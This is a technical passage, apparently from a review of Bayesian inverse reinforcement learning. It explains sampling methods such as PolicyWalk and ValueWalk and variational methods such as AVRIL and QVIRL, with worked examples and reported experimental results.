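The rule in step 4 uses only a ratio of posterior probabilities, so $P(D)$ cancels and nobody has to compute it.

At the fork with the uniform prior, suppose the walk is at $d = 1$ and proposes $d = 2$. The posterior ratio is 0.0717/0.0768, so the walk accepts with probability 0.93. It would accept a step from 1 to 0 with probability 0.41, and it always accepts a step from 2 to 1 because the posterior is higher at 1.

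These rules keep the walk at the right proportions. Suppose it spends 42% of its time at 1 and 39% at 2, matching the posterior. From 1, it proposes 2 half the time and accepts 93% of those proposals. From 2, it proposes 1 half the time and always accepts; its other proposals lead off the grid, so it stays at 2. Moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 1 each make up about 19.5% of all steps, so they cancel out, a property called detailed balance.

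The fork needs no planning, but on the three squares a small change in one reward can change the optimal policy. From the middle, going on to the goal is worth 1, and turning back once first is worth 0.81. If a proposal raises the reward for turning back from 0 to 0.1, turning back is worth 0.91 and the old policy is still optimal. At 0.2, turning back is worth 1.01 and the sampler has to plan again. The robot should now shuttle between start and middle forever, which returns $0.2/(1-0.81)$, or about 1.05. PolicyWalk saves computation by first checking whether the old policy is still optimal and, if it isn't, starting the new search from that policy, which usually needs only a few corrections.

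The samples are representative only after the walk has run long enough that its starting point no longer influences them. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, PolicyWalk comes within an error $\epsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log 1/\epsilon)$ steps for $N$ states. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. They regard this as harmless because multiplying the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy.

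But the likelihood depends on $\beta$ times the reward, so shrinking the rewards while holding $\beta$ fixed means assuming that the demonstrator chooses actions much more randomly. In the proof, the posterior density stays within a constant factor of the uniform prior no matter how many states there are. The theorem doesn't cover the case where sampling is hardest, when long, informative demonstrations concentrate the posterior in a small region.

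Their 2007 experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had stopped learning just short of the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The mean of PolicyWalk's samples was closer to the true reward than the reward from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies. For a 16-state problem, they also generated random rewards and kept those that led the demonstrator to the same trajectory. On a scatter plot, these rewards closely resembled PolicyWalk's samples.

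### The mean or the most probable reward?

A program usually needs a single reward to plan with, and the best summary of the posterior depends on how one counts errors.

| Summary | Value at the fork (uniform prior) | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 1.18 | Expected squared error |
| Posterior median | 1 | Expected absolute error |
| Most probable value | 1 | Probability of missing the exact value |

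Ramachandran and Amir showed that an agent minimizes its expected loss of value by planning with the posterior mean reward, because expected return is linear in the reward. They also warned that the most probable reward may be unrepresentative when the posterior has several separate peaks.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for using the most probable reward (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate). Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, and the best policy is to try to move right in every state. The learner knows the three middle rewards and sees the demonstrator choose the best action in each state. If the learner plans with the most probable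 reward, it reproduces the demonstrator's policy, but if it plans with the posterior mean, it chooses the wrong action at the left end.

The mean falls outside the feasible reward set because the Boltzmann model gives some probability to rewards under which the demonstrator was making mistakes. An analyst who knows that the demonstrator never makes mistakes can raise $\beta$, which reduces that probability and, in the limit, brings the mean into the set.

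The prior in this example also helps the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim used normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the true values of 0.1 and 1, but allowed only rewards between 0 and 1. This restriction leaves the peaks at the true values but moves the averages to about 0.47 and 0.54. However, with a uniform prior, the MAP policy was also correct, while the mean led to wrong actions in two states.

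Choi and Kim compared the two summaries in gridworlds of 576 and 1,024 squares, with 10 trajectories of 50 steps. They report that MAP was consistently closer to the true reward weights and that its policy lost less value. Their table supports this when the prior is the normal distribution that generated the weights. In the smallest problem, the error in the weights was 0.83 for MAP and 0.86 for the mean, and their policies lost 0.16 and 2.21 in value. With a uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four problems where they ran both (3.27 against 4.45 in the smallest), though its policy lost more value in three of them.

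With the correct prior, the mean should have had the lowest squared error, at least on average. Its error was slightly above the lowest, which suggests that the sampler hadn't converged or that the demonstrators didn't follow the Boltzmann model.

The MAP estimate also links Bayesian IRL to older rules for picking a reward. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known optimal policy returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim showed that several other methods also correspond to MAP estimation, including maximum-entropy IRL, which uses a uniform prior and a likelihood over whole trajectories. An analyst who uses one of these methods has in effect chosen a prior, perhaps unintentionally.

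### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk needs the Q-values of every candidate reward, and computing them can require planning from scratch. This takes a fraction of a second in a small grid, but in a video game it means training a reinforcement learning agent. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) puts the time for one sample at more than 10 hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century on one machine.

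PolicyWalk's small steps make this worse. Each accepted proposal changes one reward by one grid step, so consecutive samples are almost identical. Larger jumps would usually land on improbable rewards, so the sampler would reject them.

ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, reverses the calculation. It proposes a set of Q-values and works out which reward would produce them:

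$$R = (I - \gamma P)\,Q.$$

Here $R$ and $Q$ are lists with one number for each state–action pair, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each entry of $P$ is the probability that one state–action pair leads to another if the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$-value in the next state. The equation is the rearranged Bellman equation in matrix form, and evaluating it takes one matrix multiplication.

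In the example with three squares, the Q-values are 0.9 for moving from start to middle, 1 for going on to the goal and 0.81 for turning back. Subtracting 0.9 times the best value available at the next square gives

$$0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0, \qquad 1 - 0 = 1, \qquad 0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0,$$

which are the true rewards.

The likelihood comes straight from the Q-values. The prior needs a correction because the analyst stated it for rewards and the sampler moves among Q-values. Equal volumes of Q-values can correspond to unequal volumes of rewards, and the determinant of $I - \gamma P$ measures the difference:

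$$P(Q \mid D) \;\propto\; P_R\big((I-\gamma P)Q\big)\;\det(I-\gamma P)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $P_R$ is the prior density over rewards.

On the three squares, the determinant is 1 when the best plan is to go to the goal and $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ when the best plan is to shuttle forever. In a loop, a small change in reward accumulates into a large change in Q-values, so the set of rewards that favour shuttling maps to a region of Q-values about five times its size. Without the correction, the sampler would visit those rewards about five times as often as it should.

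Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless found that leaving out the determinant did not significantly change their samples, probably because the determinant depends only on which action is best in each state. If the demonstrations leave little doubt about the policy, the determinant is nearly constant across the rewards that fit them, and a constant factor does not affect the sampling.

The reversed calculation also makes it easy to compute gradients, which give the direction in which the posterior rises fastest. The choice of the best next action in $P$ has sharp jumps, so ValueWalk replaces it with a smooth approximation that still strongly favours the highest Q-value. It can then use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current Q-values as the position of a ball on a landscape where more probable positions lie lower. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while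 and proposes the place where it ends up. Because the ball rolls along the valleys, a proposal can be far from the current position and still have a good chance of acceptance. A variant called the no-U-turn sampler stops the ball when it starts to double back. Bajgar and colleagues proved that if the walk over Q-values satisfies detailed balance, so does the accompanying walk over rewards, so the reward samples come from the right posterior in the long run.

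They measured speed in seconds per effective sample. Successive samples resemble one another, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average. To measure the two improvements separately, they also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but still samples rewards.

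| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, while ValueWalk would take about 13 minutes. Using gradients makes sampling 13 times faster, and switching to Q-values makes it another 24 times faster. In the smallest world, gradients hardly help, and nearly all of the speedup comes from switching to Q-values. These results cover three sizes of one grid layout with known transition rules, so they are weak evidence of how sampling time would grow in other kinds of environment.

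The smallest world, a 3×3 grid, also shows what the posterior looks like. The agent starts at the top left, the top right square ends the run with a reward of 10, and the square between them has a reward of −30. Bajgar and colleagues recorded 50 steps by a demonstrator and gave each square's reward an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching samples, as expected, because they target the same posterior.

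Most of the probability lay near the true rewards, but the distributions were far from normal. The one for the dangerous square had a long tail on one side. The reward at the goal could be positive or slightly negative, because a demonstrator may head for the exit either to collect something there or to escape unpleasant squares. In the samples where the goal's reward was negative, other squares had negative rewards too. A table of separate averages for the nine squares wouldn't show this link. AVRIL, a variational method that fits independent normal distributions instead of sampling, couldn't represent it.

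When states are continuous, their Q-values cannot all be listed, so ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that computes them. The prior over rewards is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar states tend to have similar rewards. Without a model of the environment, the method estimates each reward from the single next state in the data.

Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft, with 1 to 15 demonstrations. ValueWalk's apprentice reached roughly the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL's. Its predictions of actions in held-out demonstrations also improved with more demonstrations, while AVRIL's did so reliably only in the landing task. But ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. The networks also had only 8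 to 48 hidden units, so these experiments don't show that sampling would work with the much larger networks that image data require.

Sampling remains in use where problems are small enough. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how to choose which demonstrations to request next. Its experiments used PolicyWalk in a structured environment and ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward, restarting the sampler after each new demonstration. In their 2026 work on a variational method, Bajgar and colleagues used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per problem as the reference posterior in 8×8 grids, but they describe MCMC methods as hard to scale beyond small environments.

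### Avoiding planning, or doing less of it

Bayesian REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, removes planning from the likelihood by using different data. It needs a set of demonstrations and judgements about which of two is better. The probability that trajectory $j$ beats trajectory $i$ is

$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{e^{\beta w^{\top}\Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w^{\top}\Phi_i}+e^{\beta w^{\top}\Phi_j}},$$

where $\Phi$ lists a trajectory's feature totals and $w$ the reward weights. This is the formula for the fork, with whole trajectories in place of left and right. The totals don't depend on the weights, so the program computes them once, and each new proposal takes only a few multiplications. For Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained a neural network to extract 64 features from the screen, froze it and sampled only the weights on those features. With 12 ranked demonstrations, a laptop drew 100,000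 samples in about five minutes.

In all five games, agents trained on the posterior mean scored higher on average than the best demonstration. They also outscored agents trained on the MAP reward in three of the games, including the racing game Enduro, where the scores were 488 and 135. The method is fast, but its posterior ignores any uncertainty about the features themselves, and someone has to supply the rankings. Ordinary Bayesian IRL did significantly better in small gridworlds with more than five demonstrations, all of them optimal.

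BO-IRL keeps the planning but tries to do it for fewer rewards. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, fit a Gaussian process to the likelihoods of the rewards tried so far, use it to predict the likelihoods of others, and plan next for the reward with the largest expected improvement. Standard versions of this technique assume that nearby inputs have similar outputs, which fails here because shaped rewards can be far apart and explain the behaviour equally well. The method therefore describes each reward by how strongly it favours each demonstration over random trajectories from the same starting state:

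$$\rho_\tau(R) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of the demonstration $\tau$ and the sum covers the random trajectories $\tau'$. Shaping adds almost the same amount to every long trajectory from a given start, so it cancels, and equivalent rewards land on the same point.

In a model of a Swedish road network, BO-IRL matched the demonstrator's return after 2 iterations on average, compared with 98 for Bayesian IRL. In a gridworld, it needed 16 iterations instead of 630, but succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 80% for Bayesian IRL. BO-IRL's Gaussian process measures uncertainty about the likelihood of untried rewards, not the posterior probability that a reward is the true one. A high likelihood also didn't guarantee a good policy. In a robot-arm task, the success rate fell in later iterations, when the search found rewards that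 explained the demonstrations better but also rewarded the arm for stopping well short of its target.

### Several demonstrators with different rewards

All of these methods assume that one reward explains all the demonstrations. If half the drivers in a dataset want to save time and the other half want to save fuel, the recovered reward may describe neither group. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) infers the number of groups from the data with a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new group. Its Gibbs sampler updates some unknowns while holding the rest fixed, then updates the others in turn. It first assigns each trajectory either to an existing group, with probability proportional to the group's size times the likelihood of the trajectory under its reward, or to a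 new group. It then proposes a small change to each group's reward weights and accepts or rejects it much as PolicyWalk does, and computing each likelihood still requires planning.

On a 10×10 grid with coloured objects and two types of demonstrator, the sampler sorted all 20 trajectories correctly after 500 sweeps. This success may have depended on the length of the run, since with the same settings but only 300 sweeps, the sampler found three groups and sorted the trajectories poorly.

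Correct sorting also didn't guarantee correct rewards. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the weight vectors to length 1 and found an average distance of 1.355 between the true and recovered ones, close to the 1.414 between two perpendicular, and so unrelated, vectors of that length. A single maximum-entropy reward fitted to all the trajectories was slightly closer to the true ones, at 1.194.

With three types, the sampler scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on an index where 0 means random grouping and 1 means perfect grouping. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute this to overlapping behaviour. Their default grid contained no blue objects, so the demonstrators who liked blue and disliked red could only show that they avoided red. Splitting the trajectories among eight processors made the program 4.79 times as fast, but the grouping score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusted the weights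 separately, and the step that merged their results treated groups as different if their weights differed by more than a millionth. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose letting one process update all the weights, which should prevent this error but wouldn't help separate demonstrators whose behaviour looks alike.

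## How do variational methods replace sampling, and what do they give up?

Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimisation problem. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions over rewards, such as the normal distributions, and a program searches the family for the member closest to the posterior. A neural network trained by gradient descent can output that member's parameters, so the method is practical for problems where sampling would take days. But the result always has the shape of the chosen family, even if the posterior has a different shape.

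### The evidence lower bound

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(R) - \log P(R \mid D)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ averages over rewards drawn from $q$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Nobody can compute this directly, because it contains the posterior. Substituting Bayes' theorem for $P(R \mid D)$ and rearranging gives

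$$\log P(D) = \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D \mid R)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big)\Big\} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R \mid D)\big).$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the part in braces lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Computing the part in braces requires only the likelihood and the prior. It is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it can never exceed $\log P(D)$, where $P(D)$ is known as the evidence.

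The ELBO has two terms. The average log-likelihood is high when $q$ favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and on its own it would put all the weight on the single best one. The KL term charges $q$ for moving away from the prior. At the fork with four possible values of $d$ and a uniform prior, they trade off like this:

| Candidate $q$ | Average log-likelihood | KL from the prior | ELBO |
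|---|---|---|---|
| The prior (equal weight on all four values) | −3.56 | 0 | −3.56 |
| All weight on $d = 1$ | −2.57 | 1.39 | −3.95 |
| Half on $d = 1$, half on $d = 2$ | −2.60 | 0.69 | −3.29 |
| The posterior | −2.81 | 0.27 | −3.08 |

The posterior reaches the ceiling because its value, −3.08, is the logarithm of the evidence, 0.0459. If the analyst's family contains only distributions that split their weight equally between two values, the best member is the one on 1 and 2. It comes fairly close to the ceiling, but it assigns a probability of 100% to the demonstrator preferring left, while the posterior assigns 81%.

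Simple families often understate uncertainty. The divergence averages over $q$, so it penalizes $q$ heavily for covering improbable rewards and very little for leaving out probable ones. If two rewards have a joint normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the closest pair of independent normal distributions has standard deviations less than half the true ones. Correlations like this are common in IRL because demonstrations often reveal only differences between rewards. At the fork, if $r_L$ is high, $r_R$ must be fairly high too.

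### AVRIL: a distribution over rewards and a single Q-function

The average log-likelihood still depends on the Q-values of every reward that $q$ might produce. Training $q$ by gradient descent would require planning for each sampled reward and then differentiating the resulting Q-values with respect to that reward. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning). They wanted to learn from hospital records and could not let a half-trained policy try treatments on patients, so AVRIL uses only the recorded demonstrations.

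AVRIL trains two neural networks together:

1. A reward network takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. These define a normal distribution $q_\phi$ for the reward there.
2. A Q-network outputs one number, $Q_\theta(s,a)$, for each action. The Boltzmann model turns these numbers into action probabilities, so this network also serves as the apprentice policy.
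3. A penalty ties the networks together. The rearranged Bellman equation turns the Q-network's outputs into an implied reward, $Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$, where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action in the demonstration. The penalty is large if the reward network gives this implied reward a low probability.

Training maximises the sum, over all recorded transitions, of

$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a))\,\|\,P(R(s,a))\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big).$$

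With only the first term, this would be behavioural cloning. The KL term keeps the reward near the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Chan and van der Schaar call their own use of one Q-network "theoretically suspect", because Q-values belong to a particular reward and no single set of them can represent a whole distribution over rewards.

On intensive-care records, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics with higher accuracy than the five other imitation methods Chan and van der Schaar tested. The learned reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so we can't tell from these data whether AVRIL recovered it. When Chan and van der Schaar discarded the Q-network and trained a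 new policy on the learned reward, it did slightly worse than AVRIL's own policy. In three simulated control tasks, AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level with at most 15 demonstrations, though some specialised imitation methods needed fewer.

### How AVRIL's answer differs from the sampled posterior

Sampling gives the correct posterior in the 3×3 world from the ValueWalk experiments, where the demonstrator walks around an obstacle to reach the goal, so AVRIL's result can be checked against it. AVRIL took 43 seconds to converge, and Bajgar and colleagues found three errors in its result.

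AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow. For some squares, its distributions were visible next to the sampled ones only after the reward axis was magnified by a factor of about four. The true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were both extremely improbable under AVRIL's posterior.

In a known environment, each set of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, so ValueWalk can work backwards from Q-values to rewards. Fixing a single set of Q-values, as AVRIL does, would therefore leave no uncertainty about the reward. AVRIL reports some variance only because its penalty lets the reward deviate a little from the one those Q-values imply.

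This variance, $\sigma^2$, has little to do with the evidence, because it appears in the KL term and the penalty but not in the likelihood. For a single transition with an implied reward of 0, the KL term and the penalty balance at $\sigma^2 = 1 - \lambda$. The reward keeps its prior variance at $\lambda = 0$, keeps half of it at $\lambda = 0.5$, and collapses to a single point at $\lambda \geq 1$. In the true ELBO, a wide $q$ lowers the expected likelihood because it includes rewards that explain the demonstrations badly. AVRIL loses this effect when it replaces the average over rewards with one Q-network.

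Bajgar and colleagues later saw this sensitivity in another 3×3 world, where the goal was worth 100. With $\lambda = 0.1$, AVRIL's posterior was nearly the same as the prior. With $\lambda = 0.2$, its standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, although sampling gave values between 40 and 64. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it fell below 0.001 in eight squares. The standard deviation collapses at a lower $\lambda$ here than in the single-transition calculation, possibly because each square has one reward but several actions, so the penalty counts several times. The 2021 paper gives no rule for choosing $\lambda$.

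AVRIL's reward estimate for the obstacle was no lower than for most other squares, because AVRIL updates the reward only for states in the demonstrations and the demonstrator never stepped on the obstacle. A learner that knows the map can infer that the demonstrator had a reason to avoid the obstacle, since the direct route led through it. Bajgar and colleagues fixed this error by building a version of AVRIL that uses the transition rule and applies its penalty to every state and action. ValueWalk would make the same mistake without a model of the environment, so the fault isn't specific to variational inference.

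AVRIL also returned a normal distribution for every square, because that was the chosen family of distributions, so it missed the long tail of the obstacle's reward. AVRIL could use another family, but the analyst would first have to know which shape fits. Bajgar and colleagues suggest running a sampler on a small problem to find out.

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on their own gridworld and found that the standard deviation of its reward estimates was high in squares the demonstrator rarely visited. That is the right pattern, but a method would also produce it by leaving the standard deviation at its prior value in unvisited squares and shrinking it by an arbitrary amount elsewhere.

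### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

QVIRL (Q-based Variational IRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, combines variational inference with ValueWalk's method of calculating rewards from Q-values. It fits a joint normal distribution over Q-values instead of estimating a single Q-function, then derives the distribution over rewards from it, so it requires no planning.

**The distribution over Q-values.** For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. The correlation between two Q-values is close to 1 if their embeddings nearly coincide and close to 0 if they are far apart. Modelling this correlation is essential because choices reveal only differences between Q-values. Suppose the Q-values of two actions each have a standard deviation of 10. Their difference has a standard deviation of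 about 14 if they are independent, but only 1.4 if their correlation is 0.99. A joint distribution can therefore represent near-certainty about which action is better along with great uncertainty about how good either one is.

**From Q-values to rewards.** As in ValueWalk, the reward is the Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state, which is the highest Q-value there. That maximum causes trouble, because the larger of two normal variables doesn't have a normal distribution. QVIRL uses an approximation that Clark published in 1961. For two normal variables with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and covariance $c$, the mean of the larger one is exactly

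$$\mu_1 F(\nu) + \mu_2 F(-\nu) + \omega f(\nu), \qquad \omega^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c, \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\omega},$$

where $F$ and $f$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method then pretends that the maximum is normal with this mean and variance, compares it with the third action's Q-value in the same way, and continues until it has covered every action.

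Suppose that, at the middle of the three squares, the Q-values for going on and turning back have means of 1 and 0.81 and independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives an expected maximum of 1.20, which is higher than either mean because the robot will take whichever action turns out to be better. If the Q-value for stepping from start to middle has a mean of 0.9, the mean reward for that step is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1.20$, or about −0.18.

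Bajgar and colleagues also tried a shortcut that uses only the action with the highest mean. In the example, it would put the value of the middle square at 1 and the reward at 0. Wherever the best action is uncertain, the shortcut underestimates the next state's value and so overestimates the reward. In a 3×3 world, this produced visible errors in two squares. Bajgar and colleagues still recommend the shortcut to programmers as a starting point because it is much simpler.

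Once the maximum counts as normal, the reward is a weighted sum of jointly normal variables and is normal too. If the action always leads to the same next state, with value $V'$, the variance of the reward is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q, V') + \gamma^2 \sigma_{V'}^2.$$

When $\gamma = 0.9$ and the two quantities each have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.99, the reward has a standard deviation of 1.7. If the program ignored the covariance, it would compute 13.5.

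**The likelihood.** The probability of a demonstrated action is now an average of the Boltzmann formula over uncertain Q-values, which has no exact expression. QVIRL uses the approximation

$$P(a \mid s) \approx \left[\sum_{a'} \exp\left(-\,\frac{\beta(\mu_a - \mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1 + 3\beta^2 \sigma_{aa'}^2/\pi^2}}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

where $\sigma_{aa'}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two Q-values. With no uncertainty, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model. As the uncertainty grows, the denominator shrinks the difference between the means and the probabilities move closer together. At the fork with $\beta = 1$, a mean difference of 1.39 gives an 80% chance of turning left if the difference is certain and 72% if its standard deviation is 2.

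**Training.** QVIRL minimises the negative logarithm of these probabilities plus the KL divergence between the derived distribution over rewards and the prior. This objective is close to the ELBO, but the ELBO averages the log-probability of a choice over $q$, while QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability, which is never smaller. If $q$ gives equal weight to $d = 2$ and $d = -2$, the average log-probability of a left turn is −1.13, but the logarithm of the average probability, 50%, is −0.69. QVIRL therefore penalises a wide distribution less, and its objective is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The width of its intervals then has to be checked by experiment, as Bajgar and colleagues did by comparing them with ValueWalk's samples in 100 gridworlds.

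In a small world, the program computes the KL term over all states and actions, and Bayes' theorem fixes its weight. In a continuous world, the program can evaluate only a batch of transitions at a time, and the analyst has to choose the weight. Bajgar and colleagues call this weight $\lambda$. Their $\lambda$ balances the prior against the demonstrations, whereas AVRIL's $\lambda$ ties the rewards to the Q-values. They recommend adding transitions from outside the demonstrations, such as trial runs of the apprentice, because QVIRL learns a posterior only where it has data, and uncertainty matters most where the demonstrator never went.

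In the 3×3 world where AVRIL's variances collapsed, QVIRL's distributions over state values closely matched the samples. Its distributions over rewards matched less well. Several of the sampled reward distributions were lopsided, which a normal distribution can't reproduce, but QVIRL's means and variances were roughly right.

Another small gridworld shows how an apprentice can use these distributions. The apprentice knows every reward except that of one square, which lies on a shortcut to the goal. Its only demonstration is consistent with either taking the shortcut or going around. If the apprentice plans with the mean reward, it takes the shortcut, because the shortcut's Q-value is 8.0 and the detour's is 5.2. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and it goes around.

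### Results in larger environments

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single Q-function. They used two environments in which a short list of numbers describes the state. In Lunar Lander, the apprentice fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. In Highway, the apprentice drives a car among others, changing lanes and speed, with a reward for driving fast and keeping right and a penalty for crashing.

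QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less over 10 runs. The advantage disappeared with more data, and every method matched the demonstrator's average return with 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. After a single demonstration, QVIRL gave fairly high probabilities to the actions in demonstrations it hadn't seen, whereas the other methods overfitted at first. Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core.

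QVIRL was then trained on raw images from two Atari games, using 20 demonstrations per game, which the paper describes as a first for Bayesian IRL. Bayesian REX had also worked from Atari screens, but with a frozen image network, while QVIRL trained its image network together with everything else.

| Method | Pong score | Pong, log-likelihood of unseen actions | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood of unseen actions |
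|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 |

IQ-Learn scored higher in both games, but the gaps are smaller than the combined standard errors. QVIRL was much better at predicting the demonstrator's actions. Part of this advantage comes from the approximate likelihood, which makes predictions less extreme when the Q-values are uncertain, while the other methods predicted from point estimates. QVIRL's predictions still weren't good. If the figures are averages per action, guessing at random among the six actions in standard Pong would score −1.79.

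The prior compares screens by small patches, motion, overall layout and individual pixels. Bajgar and colleagues also set the weights on these comparisons by hand, separately for each game.

None of these scores measures how well QVIRL recovered the reward. Behavioural cloning scored 19.1 in Pong without inferring a reward. A good score requires Q-values that rank the actions correctly, and a shaped or rescaled reward ranks them just as well as the true one. The Atari experiments don't compare the learned reward with the points the game awards. They show that variational Bayesian IRL can run on images and play well, but the evidence that its rewards are accurate still comes from gridworlds.

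### Methods with similar names that estimate something else

VLB-IRL also maximises a variational lower bound, but not on the evidence for a distribution over reward functions. *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gui and Doshi, 2023) introduces a binary variable for each step that records whether the action was optimal, and estimates the probability that it was in two ways. One estimate is the output of a classifier trained to tell the demonstrator's state–action pairs from the apprentice's. The other uses the reward to compute the advantage $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ and maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward until the two probabilities agree, then improves the apprentice under the new reward and repeats.

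The KL divergence in this bound compares two distributions over "optimal" and "not optimal". VLB-IRL has no prior over reward functions and outputs one trained reward network, so the analyst can't tell from it how many other rewards would have fitted the demonstrations. Gui and Doshi add that nobody has established how close their bound comes to the true log-likelihood.

They judged the method mainly by returns. On five simulated control tasks, its apprentice had a higher average return than the apprentices from the other methods they tested, and with imperfect demonstrations it outscored the demonstrator by 12% to 16% on three of the tasks. They also tracked the difference between the demonstrator's value and the apprentice's during training, and took its decline as a sign that the learned reward was approaching the true one. But that difference compares policies, so it would also shrink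 if the learned reward were a shaped version of the true one.

Distributional IRL returns a distribution over rewards, but the distribution describes randomness in the reward itself. Suppose an animal can drink from a spout that gives 0 or 2 drops with equal probability. An observer who knows these odds still can't predict how many drops the next visit will bring, and more data won't help. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) try to recover this randomness in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Bayesian IRL deals instead with the observer's uncertainty, as when the spout always gives the same amount, either 0 or 2 drops, but the observer doesn't know which. Enough data should remove that uncertainty.

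A Boltzmann demonstrator can't reveal this randomness, because its choices depend only on average returns. Wu and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of returns. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely to exceed it. Their method looks for random rewards under which the demonstrator's returns come as close as possible to dominating the apprentice's. For any random reward $r$, the shortfall is

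$$L(r) = \int \max\{0,\; F_{\text{demonstrator}}(z) - F_{\text{apprentice}}(z)\}\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability of a return of $z$ or less. They turn this into a likelihood proportional to $e^{-L(r)}$ and maximise an ELBO with the usual KL term. The formula looks like the one for a Bayesian posterior, but they read the variance of the fitted distribution as a property of the reward.

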